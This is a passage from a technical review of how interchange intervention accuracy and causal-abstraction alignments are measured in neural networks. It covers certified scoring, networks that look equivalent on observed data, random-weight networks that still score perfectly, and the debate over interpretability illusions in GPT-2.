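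The buckets also can't show where the network itself makes mistakes, because the method keeps only the inputs that the network answers correctly. Finding those mistakes would require sorting the unfiltered inputs by ordinary accuracy, as with the questions about months.

### Where the method stops working

*Bucketing the Good Apples* acknowledges that someone must supply the task, the high-level model and the alignment before the sorting begins. The method can show that a proposed variable hides a distinction, as it did for the formula, but it searches only among explanations that a researcher has already proposed. In the formula experiment, the researchers also knew which three comparisons to look for when they examined the buckets.

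The experiments mostly concern high-level models with one variable, and the team expects large buckets to become harder to find when variables interact and small errors accumulate. A link requires two successful swaps with one variable and six with three. If the swaps succeed independently, a density of 98% requires each swap to succeed 99% of the time with one variable and 99.7% of the time with three. If each swap succeeded 98% of the time, a three-variable model would have a density of 89%, so even a set of inputs that it describes well throughout would not qualify as a bucket.

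## Digit classifiers: how the choice and number of tests change the score

When a high-level model has hundreds of variables rather than one, the experimenter must decide how many to swap in each test, and the score can depend on that decision as much as on the model. Asiaee measured this effect in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

### Swapping a tenth of the units or half of them

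The network takes a 28-by-28-pixel image, passes it through two hidden layers of 512 units each, and outputs a digit from 0 to 9. It classifies more than 98% of test images correctly. Asiaee made smaller versions that keep 64, 128 or 256 units of the second hidden layer, and treated each as a high-level model of the original.

The versions differ in which units they drop and what replaces them. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) describes the main options. A "soft intervention" replaces each dropped unit with a weighted sum of the kept units plus a constant. Variance-based pruning drops the units whose values vary least between images and replaces each with its average value. Another version drops units at random, for comparison.

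Each test draws a base image and a source image. Each kept unit takes its value from the source with probability p, independently of the others. The test makes the same swap in both networks and succeeds if they predict the same digit. With 256 kept units, a test swaps about 26 units at p = 0.1 and about 128 at p = 0.5.

| Smaller version | Units kept | IIA at p = 0.1 | IIA at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
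| Variance-based | 256 | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Soft intervention | 256 | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Random choice of units | 256 | 0.954 | 0.521 |
| Soft intervention | 64 | 0.929 | 0.462 |
| Variance-based | 64 | 0.633 | 0.364 |

These models are too large to simulate by hand. Even with 256 units in the second layer, a single image takes about 535,000 multiplications. The experiment is useful here because it shows how much the score can change with heavier edits. Someone who saw only the 0.984 would expect fewer than two wrong predictions in 100 edits, but the heavier edits produce 44. None of the 12 versions Asiaee compared reached 0.90 at p = 0.5.

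The scores fall unevenly as p rises. In a separate check at four values of p, they stayed between 0.94 and 0.99 up to p = 0.2, then dropped to 0.674 at p = 0.5. The similarity measure also began to matter at p = 0.5, where comparing the two networks' probabilities instead of their top answers gave 0.578.

The design of the test probably explains part of the drop. During a swap, the 256 units that exist only in the original network keep the values they had on the base image. The smaller version replaces these units with constants or with formulas whose results depend on the swapped values. The more units are swapped, the more the two networks' inputs to the final layer can differ.

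The high scores at p = 0.1 should also be compared with a no-effect baseline. If changing 26 units rarely changes the original network's prediction, most of these tests only check whether the two networks agree about the base image. For example, if 95% of the tests leave the prediction unchanged, a score of 0.984 could mean a success rate as low as 68% on the other 5%.

Neither value of p gives direct evidence about very small edits. With 256 units and p = 0.1, fewer than one in ten billion draws would swap at most one unit.

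### Combinations of activations that never occur

A low score at p = 0.5 may matter little to someone who wants ordinary predictions, because half the swapped layer comes from one image and half from another, a mixture that perhaps no real image produces. Grant, Han and colleagues give a simple example with two units in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). Suppose the natural pairs of values fill a circle of radius 1. Copying the first value of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre.

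They measured such shifts in three common methods, including the one that Wu and colleagues used on Alpaca. A shift is harmless for most purposes if it doesn't affect the later layers. But it can also activate a pathway that is dormant on every natural input, which may then produce a wrong answer or even the predicted one. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds such pathways to real models without changing their behavior on the benchmark's prompts, so that researchers can check which detection methods catch the misleading swaps.

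Heavy swaps can therefore make a high-level model look worse or better than it is for ordinary use. But ordinary accuracy can't replace these tests if someone plans to edit the network. In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, a soft-intervention version of an image classifier kept 128 of 256 units and still classified about 86% of test images correctly, but its IIA at p = 0.5 was 0.28.

### How far a score can be from the truth

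A score from a sample of swaps is an estimate of the score over the whole test distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the error. If someone fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance and draws each one independently, the estimate will lie within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05. With 1,000 tests, the margin is about 0.043, so a measured score of 0.90 means a true score between about 0.86 and 0.94. A margin of 0.01 takes 18,445 tests. The independence condition is easy to overlook: 1,000 swaps among the same 50 images are less informative than 1,000 swaps that each use new images.

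The formula is cautious because it requires only that each result lie between 0 and 1. Results vary less when nearly all tests succeed. For a score near 0.99, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.006 from 1,000 tests.

Even when the average score has a narrow margin of error, the tests may have missed a rare failure. If a failure affects a share $f$ of all possible tests, a random sample needs about $3/f$ tests to have a 95% chance of including it. The exact number is 299 tests for a failure in one case in 100, and 2,995 for one in 1,000.

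Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, measured how many tests it takes to expose a false high-level model of networks built to rank the numbers in a list. The model they wrote is wrong only when the first number is the smallest, which happens in one in 15 lists of 15 numbers. The number of tests needed grew in proportion to the length of the list, as they had calculated it would. They conclude that this number depends on how rare the error is and not on the depth or width of the network.

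### Stopping when the result looks good

The 0.043 margin applies when the researcher decides on 1,000 tests in advance and runs all of them. In practice, people often look at the results as they come in and stop once the score seems good enough. The running average moves up and down by chance, so they tend to stop when it happens to be high. If they compute an ordinary 95% interval based on the normal curve at each of ten equally spaced checks, at least one of those intervals will miss the true value about 19% of the time.

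A confidence sequence fixes this by giving an interval after every test, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the checks. The first check gets about 3%, the second about 0.8%, and the $n$-th gets $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$, where $\delta = 0.05$. These amounts never total more than 5%, however long the experiment runs. The resulting intervals are wider, extending about 0.095 either side after 1,000 tests instead of 0.043.

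A method based on betting avoids most of that penalty. To test whether the true score could be as low as 0.90, the method tracks an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets on agreement in every test. With the largest bet the method allows, the gambler's money grows by 5% after each agreement and shrinks by 45% after each disagreement. If the true score were exactly 0.90, these bets would be fair, since 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1. The gambler would then have at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the money reaches $20, we can therefore reject 0.90 with 95% confidence, no matter when we stop.

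With no disagreements, the money passes $20 after 62 tests. Asiaee's method, which adjusts the size of the bet as results arrive, took 64 tests to certify a score of at least 0.90 for the 256-unit variance-based version at p = 0.1, while the Hoeffding sequence took 1,141. For the soft-intervention version, Asiaee's method took 93 tests and the Hoeffding sequence took 1,219.

Both methods need many more tests when the true score is close to the threshold. For the 128-unit variance-based version, which scored 0.917, even the betting method needed 4,725 tests to certify 0.90, and the Hoeffding sequence had not done so after 10,000.

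### Searching for failures and choosing a winner

Someone who suspects a weakness may test it more often than it would come up by chance. The plain average then gives the wrong score because it counts the suspected cases too heavily. Reweighting corrects this by multiplying each result by the test's normal probability divided by its probability under the targeted sampling.

Suppose 1% of swaps always fail and the rest always succeed. A researcher draws 70% of the tests from the normal distribution and the other 30% from the kind of swap suspected of failing. Failures then make up 30.7% of the results. Weighting each failure by 0.01/0.307, or about 0.033, brings the estimated failure rate back to 1%. Ten tests drawn this way have a 97% chance of including a failure, compared with about 10% for ordinary sampling.

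Asiaee's results are less favourable to targeted tests than this example. A search that learned from earlier failures needed a median of 118 tests to show that the 256-unit soft-intervention version scores below 0.70 at p = 0.5. Ordinary sampling needed 88, although the search was faster in three of the five matched runs. Failures were so common in that setting that there was little need to look for them. The search needed 3,800 tests to certify a score of at least 0.90 for the 128-unit variance-based version at p = 0.1, while ordinary sampling needed 1,217. Targeted tests make most sense when failures are rare and the aim is to find one.

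Choosing the best of several candidates also biases the score upward, as it did with the GPT-2 alignments. If 12 versions all had a true score of 0.90 and each went through 1,000 independent tests, the best would typically show about 0.915 by luck. Dividing the permitted error among the 12 (the Bonferroni correction) widens the Hoeffding margin from 0.043 to 0.056. Another option is to remeasure the winner on new swaps.

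Asiaee recommends comparing two candidates by giving both the same swaps and analysing the difference between their results. At p = 0.5, the 256-unit soft-intervention version beat a random choice of units by 3.3 percentage points. That difference was larger than the betting margin of 1.6 points but smaller than the Hoeffding margin of 6.7, so only the betting method could show that the advantage was real.

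### What a certified score leaves unproved

All of these methods certify an average over one stated test distribution, so a certificate for p = 0.1 doesn't apply to p = 0.5. They also don't establish whether the high-level model captures the right causal structure.

Méloux and colleagues tested how well various measures distinguish a correct high-level model from a faulty one. They took simulated systems such as a gas, a predator-prey population, and a processor chip, paired each with a high-level explanation known to be correct, and then introduced faults. In six controlled experiments with subtle faults, IIA detected two of the faults.

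One reason is that IIA compares only outputs. Another is that researchers usually swap only the parts that the high-level model includes, so the test may never reveal that the model leaves out a part that matters. Méloux and colleagues propose Causal Abstraction Error, a measure that also overwrites the left-out parts with random values and counts any resulting change in the output as an error. It detected the faults in all six experiments.

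In the digit experiment, the left-out parts are the dropped units. Asiaee's swaps never change these units in the original network, so the scores don't measure the effects of editing them. The new measure still depends on someone supplying a pairing between the high-level model and the network, and a sufficiently contrived pairing could pass it too.

### Networks that agree on every observed image

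Two explanations can also fit the same images equally well but make very different predictions after a change. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) built a task to show this in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. Each image contains three handwritten digits in red or green ink, which serve as a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. A digit counts as large if it is 5 or more. A small pointer selects the left digit and a large pointer selects the right one. The correct answer is yes if the selected digit is large.

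In every image the auditor observes, large digits are red and small digits are green. A network could therefore use colour instead of size and make no mistakes on these images. With a red 7 as the pointer, a green 2 on the left and a red 9 on the right, both rules select the 9 and answer yes. If we recolour the 9 green, the size rule still gives yes, but the colour rule gives no.

Khanzadeh and colleagues audited 50 networks against the intended high-level model, which follows digit size. They measured how often this model mispredicts a network's answer after edits that change one or two of six properties (the size and colour of each of three digits).

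| Networks | Number | Accuracy when colour matches size | Edits that the intended model mispredicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour always matched size in training | 5 | 100.0% | 52% |
| Matched 99% of the time | 5 | 99.7% | 6% |
| Matched 90% or 50% of the time | 10 | 98.6% | 1% |
| Trained on assigned mixtures of size and colour rules | 20 | 99.0% | 33% |
| Pointer bypasses its usual unit | 10 | 100.0% | 52% |

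The 52% figure is for the five networks trained on images where colour always matched size. These networks learned to use colour. The ten bypass networks have the same rate on image edits. The average rate over all 50 networks is about 30%.

We can derive the 52% from the task. There are six ways to change one thing and 15 ways to change two, for 21 edits in total. The two rules disagree after 12 of these edits if one digit is large and the other small, and after 10 if both are large or both are small. The average is 11 out of 21, or 52%. A different set of edits would give a different figure. In a second study, which used continuous shades between green and red, the intended model mispredicted 6% of small edits to networks that relied on colour, and 32% when the limit on edit size was doubled.

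These edits change the image, not the inside of the network, so the 52% is an error rate for ordinary predictions on unusual images. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on between 100 and 60,000 images in which colour matched size, and the classifiers' disagreement with the size rule stayed at about 52%. When one digit in ten had the other colour, training on 60,000 images reduced the disagreement to 4%.

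The bypass networks show the same problem inside a network. In the other networks, a separate unit turns each digit into one bit, and the answer depends on the three bits. The bypass networks also have a pointer bit, but their answer doesn't depend on it and instead depends on the pointer's image through a second route. They respond to the tested image edits just as the colour-based networks do, but flipping the pointer bit can change only the colour-based networks' answers.

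### Certifying agreement up to a number of changes

The audit procedure starts with a list of candidate descriptions. Each digit's bit could depend on its size, on its colour, on whether it is both large and red, or on whether it is at least one of the two. Three digits with four options each give 64 candidates, all of which fit the observed images.

The procedure picks an edit on which the remaining candidates disagree, runs the network on it and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong answer. For example, recolouring the red 9 green eliminates 32 of the 64 candidates. The procedure stops when the remaining candidates agree on every edit with up to R changes. If the true description was on the list, it is still among them, so they all correctly predict the network's answer to every such edit.

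With R = 2, the procedure never needed more than six image edits to cover all 21. In a larger, six-digit version of the task, about 12 edits covered 298 edits of up to three changes. Across 53,496 runs, every certificate was correct whenever the true description was on the list.

The limit R matters because one change often can't show how the network treats the digit that the pointer doesn't select. In the example, testing how the network treats the left digit requires both redirecting the pointer and changing that digit. A certificate for R = 1 can therefore leave several descriptions that agree on all six single changes but disagree on double changes.

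Unlike a score, this guarantee covers every edit within the limit for one starting image, with no margin of error. It still has a smaller gap, because when an edit replaces a digit with one of the other size, the recorded answer is the majority over five handwritten examples, and the network may respond differently to an unusual one.

The guarantee also depends entirely on which candidates are listed. None of the 64 candidates describes a bypass network, because all of them assume that the answer depends on the pointer bit. When Khanzadeh and colleagues allowed changes to the bits as well as the image, the procedure still issued a certificate for every bypass network at R = 2, and all of these certificates were false. The candidates all gave the same wrong prediction for flipping the pointer bit, so testing that flip would not have helped the procedure distinguish between them.

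Twenty random tests run afterwards exposed 93% of these false certificates. Random tests catch common errors more reliably than rare ones. Twenty tests have an 88% chance of finding an error that affects 10% of the possible edits, but only an 18% chance of finding one that affects 1%.

### Which tests to ask for

Someone who wants ordinary predictions should ask for tests that swap nothing and use the kind of inputs they expect. If colour will always match size, the intended model predicts the colour-based networks perfectly and the 52% is irrelevant. If some digits may come in the other colour, the tests should include them about as often as they will occur.

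Someone who plans to edit the network needs tests that make the same kind of edit. If the plan is to change five particular units, the tests should swap those five together instead of using p = 0.1 or p = 0.5. The new values should come from the kind of source the person will use, and the success rate should be reported separately for edits that change the answer. If the plan also includes units that the high-level model leaves out, the tests must change those too.

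When the plan mixes several kinds of edit, separate scores are more useful than one average because the person can weight each score by how often that kind of edit will occur. If 80% of the edits will resemble the p = 0.1 tests and 20% the p = 0.5 tests, the expected accuracy of the 256-unit soft-intervention version is 0.8 × 0.984 + 0.2 × 0.559, or about 90%. The same calculation gives 93% for the variance-based one. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention strengths, which makes this calculation possible. If the person can't say how heavy the edits will be, the lowest reported score is the safest to plan with.

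## Untrained networks that score 100%: when the alignment does the work

In most experiments with IIA, researchers train the alignment map until the swaps succeed. A flexible enough map can make them succeed by itself, and the score is then weak evidence about the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports an extreme case in which language models with random weights reach 100% IIA on a task they cannot do.

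### A map that can match any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved, under five assumptions, that any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, as long as the alignment map is unrestricted. The result covers swaps whose values come from running the network on other inputs, which is how researchers normally test.

| Assumption | Why it is plausible |
|---|---|
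| Someone could number all the possible inputs in a list | This is true of texts and digital images |
| No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer | It holds with probability 1 for transformers, the usual design for language models, when their weights are random and their arithmetic is exact |
| At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer | It seems to hold for language models in practice |
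| The network has room for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with a unit to spare in every layer | Modern networks are much larger than most algorithms that people propose |
| The network answers every input correctly | Researchers usually study networks that can do the task |

The equality task, with AABC as the base and DDEF as the source, shows how the proof works. If the high-level model stores left equality, the swap replaces true with true, so the answer stays false. If it stores the first object instead, the swap turns the base into DABC, where both pairs are unequal, so the answer becomes true.

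The map in the proof gives every input its own tag, say 17 for AABC and 42 for DDEF, and writes the whole tag into each new coordinate. Swapping in one coordinate from DDEF then produces a mixture, with 42 in that coordinate and 17 in the others. No input produces this mixture without a swap, so the map can turn it back into any unused activations. The mixture also identifies both inputs, which is enough to look up the answer a high-level model predicts. The map can therefore match the left-equality model by turning the mixture into activations that lead the network to answer false, or match the first-object model by turning it into activations that lead to true. Infinitely many activations lead to each answer, so unused ones are always available.

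Both high-level models therefore score 100% on the same network. The map acts as a lookup table for whichever algorithm the researcher proposed, and the network only turns the chosen activations into an answer.

The fifth assumption is necessary because an input can be swapped with itself. The map is reversible, so such a swap leaves the activations unchanged and the network gives its ordinary answer. If that answer is wrong, no map can correct it. But these swaps are so rare in a random sample that a network could get every input wrong and still have an IIA close to 100%.

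### Perfect scores from random weights

The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that training can find one. Sutter and colleagues tested this with three types of map. The first selects whole units, the second is a linear map like the rotation in DAS, and the third is a reversible neural network, which can transform the activations nonlinearly.

The first experiment used the equality task and a network with three layers of 16 units. With the linear map, the scores for the two models based on equalities fell substantially at the third layer, but with the flexible map they were close to 100% at every layer. A researcher using the linear map would therefore conclude that the equalities become hard to find late in the network, a pattern that does not appear with the flexible map.

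The team then applied the maps to the same kind of network before any training. The most flexible map scored over 80% in the best of five runs, against 50% for guessing. This score came from swaps not used to train the map, and the test rows were new because the objects were random vectors. Testing on new examples of the same kind therefore did not expose the problem.

The first-object model was an exception, scoring around 50% even with the flexible map. A check of 1.28 million inputs found no two with the same activations, so there was no sign that the network had broken the second assumption. The map itself was probably too small. The theorem sets no limit on how much a map can memorise, but any real map has one. This map scored over 99% on its training swaps when there were 1,000 of them, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million.

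The language-model experiment used a name-prediction task. A typical prompt is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the right answer is Juana. The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. It then outputs the other person's name. The networks were four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the task during training.

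With random weights, all four models reached an IIA of 100% under the flexible map. The two smallest scored lower after full training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that their activations had become too similar to one another for the map to extract the necessary information. The largest model starts to do the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage they tested, including before training.

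These results were not guaranteed. When the team repeated the experiment on five other training runs of the largest model, they found no good alignment for one of them, perhaps because the map's training had failed. On the smallest untrained model, the map made no progress for thousands of steps and then improved suddenly, so stopping early would have given a low score for the same network and type of map.

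Someone who trusted the 100% score and simulated the high-level model would predict that the network outputs the correct name every time. An untrained network doesn't favor the correct name, so these predictions would be about as accurate as guesses.

### Linear maps and known algorithms

Linear maps were more informative on the largest Pythia model, where their scores rose roughly with the network's own accuracy and approached 100% only when training was complete.

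Better evidence comes from networks whose algorithm the team fixed in advance. The task was to decide whether "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" is true, where P, Q and R each record whether two objects are equal. A network could compute the formula as written, or the equivalent "Q and (P or R)". The team trained some networks to hold the intermediate values of the first version in their second layer, and others to hold those of the second. They tested each network against the high-level models of both versions.

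| Algorithm the network learned | High-level model tested | IIA, linear map | IIA, flexible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | the same | about 1.00 | about 1.00 |
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | Q and (P or R) | about 0.75 | nearly 1.00 |
| Q and (P or R) | the same | about 1.00 | about 1.00 |
| Q and (P or R) | (P and Q) or (Q and R) | about 0.65 | about 1.00 |

The linear map identified the right algorithm both times, but the flexible map did not distinguish between the two. The gap under the linear map is also larger than the raw scores suggest, because the team chose the swaps so that half of them should change the answer, and a swap that never had any effect would still score 0.5. A score of 0.75 therefore guarantees success on only 50% of the swaps that should change the answer, and 0.65 guarantees only 30%.

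This test somewhat favours the linear map, because the training placed each variable in its own group of units, where a linear map can easily find it. A network trained without such guidance might store a variable in a form that no linear map can isolate, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks do. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a correct high-level model would then score low under a linear map, while a wrong one could score high under a flexible map.

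The team leans towards linear maps for the name task because their scores follow the network's ability, but says it cannot justify this preference formally. A linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task. A higher score can also occur without the map learning any of the task, because a swap may succeed on an input that the network normally gets wrong.

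### New names

The original name-prediction test used new sentences but reused the names from training. Sutter and colleagues repeated it on the largest Pythia model with one set of names for training the map and another for testing it.

On names not used to train the maps, even the flexible map failed for the untrained network. For the trained network, it still scored 100%, and the linear map scored fairly high. The flexible map had probably memorised which activations make the untrained network produce each training name, which didn't help with new names. In the trained network, it could rely on mechanisms that already handle names in general.

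The team concluded that generalisation should be central to this kind of analysis. An alignment that carries over to new cases is better evidence of how the network works than one that fits only its training data. The theorem does not contradict this, because it guarantees a perfect map only for a known list of inputs. The team compares such a map to extreme overfitting.

When a paper reports a score on held-out data, it also helps to know whether the test used new names or only new sentences with familiar names. The untrained network scored 100% with familiar names but failed with new ones.

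### A route that the network does not normally use

Linear maps have a different problem, because a swap can produce the predicted output by activating a pathway the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion.

Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Three hidden units hold $x$, 0 and $x$, and the output is

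$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3.$$

The third unit carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit disconnected because it varies with the input but cannot affect the output, and the second dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero.

Now suppose an alignment uses the direction halfway between the first two units. With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source input, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Replacing the base's component along that direction with the source's changes the base's hidden values to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is what a high-level model that stores the input would predict. The disconnected unit supplies the source's value, and the dormant unit carries it to the output. Every such swap succeeds, so IIA is 100%.

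The alignment can be used to predict the result of this particular swap, but it doesn't show that the first two units carry the signal. Setting both units to zero changes nothing, because the third unit still delivers the input. If the first two carried the signal, the network would be expected to fail.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real network, GPT-2 small, using a name task like the one above. According to earlier research, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about which of the two positions holds the repeated name, and heads in later layers read it and copy the other name. The signal travels through the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. Layer 8 also has a feed-forward block (an MLP) with 3,072 units, which seemed to contribute little to the task. Its output has only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the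 dimensions inside it are disconnected.

They used DAS to find one direction inside the block and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Each test swapped the position signal between two prompts that differed only in the order of the names. Every swap should therefore have changed the answer, and a swap with no effect would have scored close to zero. They also measured how far each swap reduced the network's log-odds for the right name. On this measure, 0% means no change, and more than 100% means the network came to prefer the wrong name on average.

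| Activations swapped | Swaps that changed the answer | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | 0.0% | −8% |
| Trained direction in the block | 4.2% | 46.7% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 0.2% | 13.5% |
| Whole residual stream | 54.8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 74.8% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, without the part that the main reading heads ignore | 63.1% | 127.5% |

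The direction in the block had a noticeable effect, but most of it disappeared when the team removed a part that could not influence the output by itself. Swapping the whole block made the network slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the corresponding test. It also pointed roughly the same way as the direction the reading heads were most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions.

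Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common. They argue that almost any feed-forward block between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it will contain a disconnected direction that varies with the signal and a dormant direction that could reproduce its effect. They found an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so it is hard to attribute the effect to anything the block had learned about names.

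Makelov and colleagues found a related problem with editing facts. ROME changes what a network recalls about a subject by making a small change to the weights of one feed-forward block. Other researchers had noticed that it works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to intervening on one direction of the activations. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention stopped working. A person could therefore predict the result of an edit correctly and still be wrong about where the network stores the fact.

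### The reply

The developers of DAS responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They accepted that such pathways exist but objected to calling them illusions. In their view, the pathways are facts about how a network represents information, and a good method should be able to find them.

Their objection to the GPT-2 evidence is the most relevant to anyone reading an IIA score. The direction in the feed-forward block changed only about 4% of the answers, although the network does the task with over 90% accuracy. They would read such a score as a failure to find the variable, so anyone who went by IIA would have rejected the supposed illusion immediately. Their own search gave about 4% in the block and 70% in the residual stream, in line with the original results.

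They also criticised the log-odds measure. If a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the log-odds fall by about half but the network's choice stays the same. That example understates the measured effect, because GPT-2 usually favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% fall in the log-odds would reduce that to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share one signal, so a component that moves the odds this far matters even if it cannot change the answer alone. Someone who plans to edit several components at once would want to know about such a component.

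A second experiment in the original paper produced much larger effects. It trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and tested it on that same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that this method aligns the network only with a trivial model that returns the source's answer, and that a direction fitted to one pair will probably not work for any other. These objections cover both main experiments, since the name task used new names, objects, places and sentence templates but had a low IIA, and the fact task had a high success rate but no held-out test.

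Their most technical objection is that a correct direction can apparently fail the test that removes the disconnected part. They applied the test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Part of that unit's direction also lies in the disconnected dimensions, because different combinations of the second and third units can cancel out. After they removed that part, a swap from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5.

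But this result depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than before. If it is rescaled to length one, as the usual swap formula requires, the swap gives 5. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy in this example, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the discrepancy larger. The correction doesn't fully fix the test, because the halfway direction between the first two units then gives 5 as well. Both directions pass the test in the toy network, so it can't distinguish the normal pathway from the dormant one.

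Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a deeper reason for this, which is that the "illusory" direction becomes the one that carries the signal if the toy network's hidden layer is described with a different set of axes. They think the distinction is still meaningful in a real network because attention heads and feed-forward blocks do different jobs, so it makes sense to treat each as a unit. The dispute is therefore partly about which parts of a network an explanation should treat as units, and no IIA score can settle that. The two sides have still worked together, as Geiger is also an author of the conference version of the original paper.

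### Choosing between several algorithms

Even with a strict limit on the map, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several algorithms could align with the same network, and that one algorithm could align with different parts of it. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Different subsets of a network's components could each reproduce its behaviour, and one subset could have several interpretations.

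A wrong explanation can pass every test. Suppose a network has two binary inputs. It copies the first to a hidden unit and then to the output, and the second has no effect. In every test case the two inputs are equal. In the high-level model, the second input determines the output, and a researcher aligns the model's intermediate variable with the hidden unit. Copying the unit's value from a case with two ones into a case with two zeros changes the output to 1, as the high-level model predicts. Every other swap also succeeds, so IIA is 100%. But if the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the high-level model predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

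Someone with several high-level models that score equally well can choose between them based on what they need to predict. The easiest model that gives the network's answers is enough for ordinary predictions on the tested inputs. To predict the result of an edit, they need a model with a variable aligned to the part of the network that the edit will change. A perfect score for a model with a different alignment is no evidence about that part.

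For new inputs, the person can narrow the choice by running the network on a case where the models disagree, as Khanzadeh and colleagues did with the digit classifiers. In the example above, one case with unequal inputs is enough. This takes much less work than another search for alignments, and it tests the kind of prediction the person wants to make.

### Controls for an alignment search

The simplest control is to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network, using the same type of map and training the map for the same amount. If the untrained copy also scores 100%, the original score is no evidence that the network learned the algorithm. If the untrained copy scores 55% and the trained network scores 95%, the map cannot have produced most of the result by itself. Several untrained copies are better than one because the search sometimes fails for unrelated reasons.

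The random rotations in the Alpaca study show only how an untrained map scores on a trained network, so they leave open what a trained map can extract from a network that has learned nothing.

Testing an untrained copy doesn't show which algorithm the trained network uses. In the experiments with known algorithms, the flexible map gave both candidates nearly perfect scores on trained networks, and a low score on an untrained copy would not have shown which one was right. The control may also miss dormant pathways. Randomising all of GPT-2 would destroy the heads that read the position signal, so the illusory direction would probably stop working, which would make it look genuine in the trained network. Randomising only the feed-forward block, as Makelov and colleagues did, leaves those heads intact and shows that the effect doesn't depend on what the block has learned.

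Limiting the map's flexibility makes a lookup table harder to build. Researchers usually use a linear map, which picked out the right algorithm in the networks where it was already known. A low score from a linear map doesn't rule an algorithm out, though, because the network may store the variable non-linearly. Researchers can instead report scores for several maps of increasing size. On the largest Pythia model, maps with one or two layers reached 100% only as training advanced, while the eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout. A high score from a small map is therefore more informative than the same score from a large one, especially if the small map fails on an untrained copy of the network.

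Researchers faced the same trade-off with probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe may memorise the answers. One remedy was to measure how much the probe could memorise and account for it. Sutter and colleagues note that others have since applied this remedy to causal abstraction. They also say that the debate over probes never produced an agreed way to balance complexity against accuracy, so a standard cut-off for alignment maps seems unlikely.

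Even a linear map restricted to one direction can use a dormant pathway, as the toy network shows. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where all the information at a given word must pass, and then checking the result by other means. Two of their checks are easy to run once a direction has been found. One swaps the whole component to see whether the effect survives, and the other removes the part of the direction that cannot influence the output. Failing either one is a reason for suspicion, although neither check can prove that the network normally uses the direction.

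Testing on held-out names, templates and values guards against memorisation. The researcher should hold out whole categories, such as every sentence that mentions certain names, because a random split of the sentences can leave every name in the training set. For the price task, this means testing on price ranges that the map did not train on, as the Alpaca team did. With the untrained Pythia model, the map scored perfectly on the names it had trained on but failed on new ones.

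This test has limits too, because a dormant pathway can generalise as well as one the model normally uses. The direction in GPT-2's feed-forward block had its effect even on names and templates that the search had never used. Success on new names is also weak evidence that an alignment will hold on new tasks or longer prompts.

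## Forecasts on unfamiliar inputs, by machine and by people

Most of the high-level models discussed so far always give the correct answer, so they predict a network's ordinary output only when the network is right. Anyone relying on such a model for an unfamiliar kind of input would first want to know whether the network is likely to handle that input correctly. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether variables located by interchange interventions can help predict this. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter language model from Meta.

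### Two ways to score a new answer

In their first method, counterfactual simulation, a program starts with familiar questions that the network answers correctly and uses DAS to find the part of the activations that aligns with the variable of interest. It then runs the network on a new question, records the answer, and copies that part of the activations into the network's runs on a sample of the familiar questions, one at a time. For each copy, the high-level model gives the answer that should follow if the network handled the new question in the usual way. The new question's score is the share of copies that produce this answer, and a high score predicts that the network answered the new question correctly.

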